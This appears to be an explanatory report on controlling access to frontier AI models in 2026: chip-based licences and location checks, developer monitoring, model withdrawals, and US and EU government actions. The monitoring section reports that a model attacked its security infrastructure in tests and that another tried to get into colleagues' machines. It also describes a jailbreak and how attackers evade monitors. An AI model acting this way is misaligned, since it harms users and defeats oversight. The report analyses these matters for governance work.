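In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes that secure hardware restrict how people use a model as well as protect its weights. A "governor" would issue digitally signed permissions, and the chips would not work without them. By default the governor would be the company that sells the chips, but it could also be another body or several acting together.

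A licence could cover a fixed amount of computing. The chip would send the governor a fresh random number, and the governor would return a signed licence containing that number, so nobody could reuse an old licence. The chip would check the signature and count down the allowance as it worked. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply. One scheme Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

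Small allowances would give the governor nearly continuous control. On a cluster that performs 10¹⁸ calculations a second, or about 1,000 H100 chips, a licence for 3.6 × 10²¹ calculations would run out after an hour at full speed:

3.6 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3,600 seconds

The governor could stop the model just by withholding the next licence. A government could use longer licences for hospitals and shorter ones for a new model it did not yet trust.

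Aguirre also wants each chip to have a list of the other chips it may connect to. This would cap the size of a cluster and could limit how fast a model runs by limiting how many chips it can use. He proposes a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing used to train a model. A regulator could use this record to check whether a model in a low tier was trained on as modest a scale as its developer claimed.

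To check a chip's location, a trusted station would send it a message and time the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the round-trip time *t* sets a maximum distance, where *c* is the speed of light:

distance ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a station within 2 milliseconds must be no more than 300 kilometres away from it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen stations would cost less than 1 million dollars over several years. A developer could use this check to keep a restricted model inside one country.

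These mechanisms are at very different stages. The table draws on Ansari's ratings from April 2026 and on Anthropic's roadmap.

| Mechanism | Use in a tiered system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of software | Release weights only to approved software | On sale, but not proven against a state with physical access |
| Proof of which model produced an answer | Detect a substituted or altered model | Prototype running on Anthropic's production systems |
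| Location checks | Keep a model in permitted places | An idea that could use features of existing chips |
| Metering of calculations | Cap total use | Basic counters on sale; tamper-resistant meters are an idea |
| Expiring licences | End access unless someone renews it | An idea with detailed circuit designs; Intel sells a similar lock for processor features |
| Lists of permitted connections | Cap the size of a cluster | An idea |
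| Speed limits in hardware | Cap how fast a model can work | An idea |
| Attested training | Verify how a developer made a model | An idea with early research protocols |

Anthropic built its prototype to check that answers from its own systems come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. Customers or regulators could rely on such a check only if they had a way to verify it without trusting the developer. Ansari's *Beyond Training* lists, among the threats that inference controls have to withstand, a company that lies about which model it is running.

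Aguirre writes that current chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his scheme. That is fair if the companies running the chips cooperate. The H100, for example, has counters that track its calculations. But its designers meant them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering when someone wants to cheat.

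Even perfect chip controls would enforce only some of a tier's restrictions. A chip can limit how much someone runs, how fast and where, but it cannot determine whether an exploit is for a defender or a criminal. Chip licences also don't stop a thief from running decrypted weights on chips outside the licensing scheme. To address this, Aguirre proposes applying the rules to nearly all advanced chips.

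### Objections to control through chips

The first difficulty is that the chip's owner has physical access to it. One proposal would put a guard processor in a sealed enclosure with each AI chip. If sensors detected an intrusion, the processor would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Its designers expect strong physical security to take several years. According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of how much the guard processor would slow the chip by inspecting everything that goes in and out.

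Ansari argues that regulators should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors similarly try to detect cheating in time, instead of making it physically impossible. This approach works well for limits on computing, where a country that tampers with a few chips gains little before an inspector notices. It is much less helpful for protecting secret weights, because a thief may need to break into only one machine, and detecting the break-in afterwards does not undo the theft.

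New hardware would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with full metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. Even if work had started in April 2026, enough chips would not be in use until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may spread to more countries, and developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links, which weakens the case for restricting connections between chips.

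Supporters of secure hardware can start with what existing chips allow, such as attestation and location checks, while manufacturers develop the other features. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while new chips are still being designed, because these features cannot be added later. This would help with models released in the 2030s but offers little for the restricted models of 2026, which will be old by then.

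Aguirre expects opposition over surveillance. He replies that a governor would need only technical measurements, such as location and the amount of computing, and no access to data or models. Outsiders could inspect the reporting software to confirm that it collected nothing else. Such a meter would intrude less than a classifier that reads every request, but it would still reveal how much computing a company or an army was using. As chips improve, the same threshold would also apply to smaller clusters and eventually to single chips.

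The most serious objection is that whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival company or another country's AI systems. Ansari thinks many states would find this power unacceptable if one party held it alone. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors, so that none could authorise a system alone.

But the same rule makes it easier to switch systems off. If a licence needs signatures from N of M governors, any M − N + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. If five of seven signatures were required, any three governors could shut down every chip in the scheme. If only three were required, blocking a licence would take five refusals, but any three governors could authorise a dangerous system. Governments could set different rules for granting and withdrawing licences, but Ansari found that nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail.

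Publishing the weights of powerful models would take this power away from whoever controls access to them. Aguirre rejects this option in the *Engineering the future* section of Keep The Future Human. He argues that safeguards can be removed from open models, and he doubts that releasing them would do much to spread power, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He prefers publicly owned or nonprofit developers, with access that depends on risk. These might distribute the benefits more widely, but someone would still have to control access.

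## Monitoring users and withdrawing access

The developer of a hosted model can check how customers use it after release and change what they are allowed to do. How much the developer can see depends largely on whether it may store their conversations. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on storing conversations with their strongest models. By the end of November, both offered business customers a compromise in which software searches the conversations for misuse but the developer's staff cannot read them.

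### What a single request does not reveal

A classifier that judges each request separately can miss an attack split across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

Repetition can also reveal an attacker. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Three hundred nearly identical blocked prompts in an afternoon are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single blocked prompt, which may be innocent work that a classifier flagged. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for storing conversations, along with espionage and extortion campaigns that only become visible across many requests.

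A developer needs records to find such patterns. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

Developers also use what they know about an account to decide how strictly to treat it. When OpenAI announced that it would treat higher-risk accounts on GPT-6 Astra more strictly, it did not explain what puts an account in this group or how a user can get out of it. Publishing the exact criteria would help attackers avoid them, but a security researcher whose work resembles an attack could get worse service without knowing why.

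Patterns across accounts can expose coordinated attackers, and monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour can reveal stolen customer credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in 2026 involved stolen business credentials, which are difficult to detect without such monitoring.

In September, Anthropic's threat intelligence report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that checked each session separately could easily have missed how large the operation was.

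Anthropic's announcement of its new safeguards also mentions fraud and cyberattacks in which agents behaved destructively on their own, but it doesn't give the number of cases or closed accounts. Those numbers would help outsiders judge how much monitoring achieves, although a rise in closed accounts could mean more misuse, better detection or more mistaken closures.

### The dispute over stored conversations

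From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be kept for 30 days. The rule applied on Anthropic's own services and on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. It changed nothing for people with personal Claude accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's answers. These organisations could keep the arrangement for older Claude models but had to give it up to use Fable or Mythos.

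By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log records each access, and the reviewers cannot alter it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These limits reduce the risk of snooping, but many customers in regulated industries still found data retention difficult. Some must follow rules about who may see legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. A company that stores its data with another firm may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts.

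Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed a system for monitoring its most advanced models without retaining customers' data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

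Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, it let eligible companies use Fable for their internal work without retention. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, some vetted security customers could keep zero retention for that model too.

So for about twelve weeks, some customers used these models without the stored records that Anthropic had considered necessary in June. Anthropic's live classifiers and usage rules still applied, and it could withdraw the exception after misuse. The added risk was probably small for Fable. The exception for Mythos is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning, because Mythos customers were already subject to fewer safeguards.

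### How private monitoring works

A company that uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards supplies storage in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. The system keeps the company's prompts and the model's answers there for 30 days. The records may also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the records for 15 minutes at a time.

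If the software finds a possible threat, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot read the conversations.

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, works similarly. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who appeals can choose to share the conversations with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, customers must set up this system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention. They therefore cannot use OpenAI's most permissive security model without some monitoring across conversations.

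| Arrangement | Where the records are | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for Mythos-class models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations, for a small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Alerts and other metadata |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert |
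| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted on servers that OpenAI manages | No conversations, unless the law requires human review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, for flagged conversations | Flagged conversations |

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention that applies to all customers. It keeps images that its classifiers flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because US law requires companies to report such material.

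Both systems leave gaps. The developer has to rely on the customer to investigate properly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a company now has to provide staff to deal with the alerts, which a large bank can afford more easily than a small clinic. If the culprit works in the customer's security team, they may receive the alert themselves. Anthropic would still know that something had happened, but would have little evidence for deciding whether to cut off access.

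An attacker may also escape notice by spacing the relevant requests more than 30 days apart. Someone who spreads an operation over several companies' accounts may be harder to catch because each company holds its own records and keys. The developer could compare the alerts, but not the conversations that triggered them.

Customers may get less privacy than they expect. Exame reports that Anthropic's system covers requests sent through its main API but does not automatically cover data stored by some other features, such as uploaded files, batch job results and Claude Managed Agents sessions. A company that uses these features may still leave data with Anthropic.

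The technology is also unfinished. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are awkward because the developer has to change the scanning software as attackers change their methods, and the customer has to trust each new version with its data.

### Monitoring the model's own actions

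OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra and similar models pause or end a task when an action looks unauthorised, even if the user is honest. These checks are a second layer of protection in case the model's training fails.

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to measure the effect of the training. The test gave models the hardest tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, did this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but models increasingly recognise tests, so OpenAI has good reason to keep monitoring them in real use.

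There is less evidence about how well the monitors work. The ones in OpenAI's products resemble those it uses internally. OpenAI tested an internal monitoring system by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

In one missed case, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried to get into colleagues' machines, without a good reason. The attempts on the colleagues' machines failed, which may explain the low rating, but a customer might reasonably consider them more serious. The test also used cases that OpenAI already knew about, so it does not show how the monitors would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

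OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for these monitors. Even a very low rate could be a problem for an agent that takes many actions. If a monitor wrongly stopped one action in 10,000, independently of the others, a task with 100 actions would have a 1% chance of an interruption. A task with 10,000 actions would have a 63% chance:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A false alarm does the most damage in the API, where no user can approve the action and let the task continue. A company that runs an agent overnight might find in the morning that the agent stopped after an hour. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user can approve the action, but after many needless warnings may start approving actions without reading the warnings.

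Anthropic's new safeguards also look for agents that go beyond what the user intended. Because the software scans stored records only from time to time, it may find the problem after the agent has acted. OpenAI's checks are better suited to preventing harm, but their false alarms interrupt more work.

### From a warning to a shutdown

When monitoring finds a problem, the developer has to choose a response that is strong enough without doing needless harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, described five types of response for models whose developers control access:

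- blocking particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
- restricting its abilities or features, for example by filtering its answers
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

Developers can combine these responses. O'Brien and colleagues thought developers would need them because tests before release cannot find every danger. Users may also make a released model more capable by giving it new tools.

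In one of their invented examples, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour. This makes AI agents much more useful, but political groups use them to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents work together to steal secrets about computer chips. After journalists expose the political campaign, the company brings back the lower limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions.

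Developers have since used several of these responses, as well as milder ones such as warnings and a switch to an older model.

| Response | Example from 2026 | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the customer | Anthropic's software sends a Safety Case to the customer's security team | Depends on the next scan and on the customer's staff |
| Cut off a user | Anthropic ended unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | Within 90 minutes of learning about it |
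| Restrict an ability | Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after a jailbreak in June | In place when the model returned in July |
| Use an older model | Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block | During the request |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic took Fable 5 offline after a US government order | Within days |

Finding a problem can take much longer than fixing it. In the Mythos Preview case, the intruders had apparently been using the model for about two weeks before Anthropic's 90-minute response.

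OpenAI and Anthropic can also withdraw a customer's privacy arrangement before withdrawing access to the model. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It may then store conversations that its classifiers flag and have staff read them, which gives it more evidence before it closes an account. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing before ending zero retention, so a customer misusing the model would have time to stop or move elsewhere.

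Developers also retire models for ordinary reasons. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to the most capable security model available to them. The advance notice gives customers time to test a replacement while the old model still works, which they may not have if a model is withdrawn in an emergency.

### What it costs to withdraw a model

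The more businesses depend on a model, the more harm a developer does by withdrawing it. Anthropic discussed its new safeguards with a quarter of the companies on the Fortune 100 list of the largest US companies, and with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. If many of them used the same model for essential work, a sudden shutdown could disrupt them all at once.

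O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers allow for withdrawals in their contracts and prepare alternatives for customers. An older model is the obvious alternative, but it may fail at tasks that a company designed for its successor. A developer could exempt hospitals or power companies from a shutdown, but the dangerous model would still be running, and the exempt accounts would become more valuable to thieves.

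A developer may also hesitate to withdraw access because it could lose money, damage its reputation or face legal claims, while competitors that kept similar models on sale could gain customers. O'Brien and colleagues warned that cautious companies might fall behind without cooperation across the industry.

The events of 2026 are limited evidence of what a developer would do. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at some cost to itself, but no customers depended on that model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the government ordered it to, which shows that rapid withdrawal is possible but not that Anthropic would have chosen it.

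Anthropic's change of policy on data retention is more informative. The company introduced an unpopular safeguard even though it expected to lose business, then announced a replacement twelve weeks later, after customers had objected and OpenAI had offered an alternative. Anthropic kept monitoring, but customers who choose the new system can prevent Anthropic's staff from reading flagged conversations. Commercial pressure probably helped to bring about this change.

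Withdrawing a leading model would cost far more than changing a retention rule. Anthropic has also had new shareholders to answer to since its stock market debut in November, which Metz describes as the largest in history. Closing individual accounts or restricting one ability will probably be much easier for developers. Those measures can deal with a malicious customer or a known jailbreak, but may not be enough if the fault is in the model that all customers share.

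## What governments decide about access

The largest model withdrawal of 2026 came in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Over the following months, American officials also influenced which companies could use new models first. They acted mainly through letters, requests and voluntary agreements, because Congress had passed no law for the purpose. The European Union does have such a law. Since August it has been able to restrict the sale of a dangerous model in Europe, but it cannot make an American developer supply a model there.

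### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for testing how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a tested model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model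 next.

Those 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. He also specified that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials leave out of the partner group cannot sue under it. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

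### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had placed both models under export controls that barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

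Anthropic complained the same day that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

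The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5.

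*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and a very different one from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also claimed that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after it refused.

Anthropic's technical claim is the easier one to check because the company named the models that could do the same thing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, and its tests do not show whether the company had refused an earlier request.

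Few officials appear to have had a formal say in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein says nobody had previously used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

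If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, export law treats this as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing is shipped abroad. The legal dispute is about whether a company "releases" a model by letting someone send prompts and read the answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that access to the model counts as an export. A customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Commerce Department itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the ban covered all foreign nationals.

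Commerce's best reply would probably be that access gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, which is called distillation. But the rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

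Rozenshtein found the government's position more plausible. Controlled technology includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some of a model's answers might include it, for example about attack software. That argument would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. Rozenshtein also pointed out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered remote access.

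A control on the weights alone would have a stronger legal basis, but it would have been nearly useless in this case. The weights never leave the servers, so the control would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic complied with the directive, but one of its customers, the American company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its product, and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question may stay open until Commerce sends another such letter.

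The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objected in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as an inventory of goods with serial numbers. This objection applies to downloadable software but much less to a hosted model, since Anthropic was able to switch off every user by midnight. However, Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign, so a measure aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

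### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, listed in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The quoted parts of the letter contain no criteria for choosing the institutions. Semafor had earlier reported that officials worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

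Fable 5 stayed offline, although it has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known customers more than they trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique. It had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing for government research. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily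 strong. If so, they praised safeguards that another part of the department had found too weak.

The dispute exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
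- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this could give officials a reason to leave a minor jailbreak alone. But the companies drafting it also sell or host the models, so a government would need to be able to score jailbreaks itself.

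### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 unnamed customers on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. It had shown officials what the model could do, and they had asked it to start with a small group of partners. The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. AsiaOne reported that the Trump administration had approved the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Officials may have been told who the customers were without choosing them, although OpenAI would have had good reason to drop any customer they disliked.

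OpenAI cited no legal order, so an excluded customer had nothing to challenge in court. Its own rules did not require the delay either, because it had rated the model below Critical in cybersecurity, which allowed a public release with safeguards. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It said it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks.

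The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI received it while a government order was keeping Anthropic's models offline. A company in that position might well agree to a request it would otherwise refuse.

### The list of trusted partners

Citing two unnamed people, CNBC reported in July that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for companies' AI releases. Both statements appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the report on ChinaTechNews. Constantin (2026) was less careful, presenting the shift as fact in the headline *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

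The denial and the report could both be accurate, because officials can help choose a model's first users, as the June order allows, without approving its release. Lutnick's annex and OpenAI's own account are stronger evidence than the unnamed sources. The annex shows the government deciding who could have one model, and OpenAI says it limited access to another at the government's request. Neither source shows that officials have dictated access to every new model since.

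The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from the left and the right wanted it published. Large developers had read it in advance, while the government had mostly left out developers of open-source models. A small developer could therefore build a model without knowing what the review would involve.

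Potential users faced similar uncertainty. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the trusted partner programme and described membership as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America. Anthropic's verification programme has faults, but it lists the evidence applicants need and states how long a decision should take. Hospitals that want to become government trusted partners have no comparable public guide, even though the June order names rural hospitals among the organisations that agencies should help to obtain defensive tools.

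### The White House Accord and the steps that followed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Accord is one page long and voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it focuses on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

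The companies agreed in the Accord to four layers of supervision. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess both, and an independent board committee will review the audits and make the company fix any problems. None of these layers covers who may use a model, so the Accord neither explains nor replaces the trusted partner programme.

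The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that broke its promises might still face legal action under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and its chairman says he will enforce existing law strictly.

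On 4 October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to recommend by 1 February 2027 how the government should oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported that the group is considering making developers report incidents. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Mandatory reporting would give officials a better basis for deciding when to restrict a model, but companies would not learn from it what standard a restriction has to meet.

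The administration met the signatories again on 3 December, and the White House announced deadlines for them, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report published by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should have announced a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and the board committee should have met. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the companies still choose their own auditors, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

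### European powers, safety institutes and licensing

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

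Developers do not need European regulators' approval before releasing each model, and regulators do not choose its users. Regulators can keep a model off the European market but cannot make a developer release one there. Lutnick's June directive covered foreign governments, so as written it would have stopped European regulators from using Fable 5 at all. A developer may also be less open with a body that can fine it. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel writes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

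Safety institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute often test models before release, partly because developers have less to fear from them, but neither of these two can block a release based on its findings. Developers can also choose not to involve them, as Anthropic did with the UK institute for Mythos 5.1.

Licensing would combine the two roles by requiring developers to get government permission before releasing a powerful model. The United States has no such system. Amodei proposed something close to it in an essay published days before Lutnick's letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein argues that if officials are going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Under a general law,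 every developer would face the same test and could prepare for it. Models would also have to queue for testing, and the government would need enough skilled testers to keep the wait short.

The American measures and the European law differ most in what an affected company can find out and contest.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who decides | Criteria | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | The president's executive powers; voluntary for developers | The NSA director sets the threshold; officials and the developer choose partners | Classified threshold | No enforceable rights under the order |
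| Directive of 12 June | Export control law, with disputed scope | Commerce Secretary | A national security concern without public details | Lawsuit, filed by a customer |
| Return of Mythos 5 on 26 June | The same export controls | Commerce Secretary | "Appropriate safeguards" and a list of institutions | No known appeal for institutions left off the list |
| GPT-5.6 preview | None cited; a government request | OpenAI, with an unclear degree of government control | Not public | No order to contest |
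| Trusted partner programme | Apparently the June order | Officials, according to unnamed sources; the White House denies approving releases | Not public | No public procedure |
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | The companies and their auditors | Four layers of supervision | No formal enforcement |
| EU powers | AI Act | European Commission | Set out in the Act | Court of Justice |

### The case for government choice, and the case against

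A government may know things about a customer that a developer cannot find out. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign service has infiltrated a telecommunications company, which passport checks and client references would not reveal. Officials may also know which software flaws other states are exploiting, and therefore which defenders most urgently need a model's help. The Amazon episode is a poor example of this advantage because the information came from a company and Anthropic could assess it within days.

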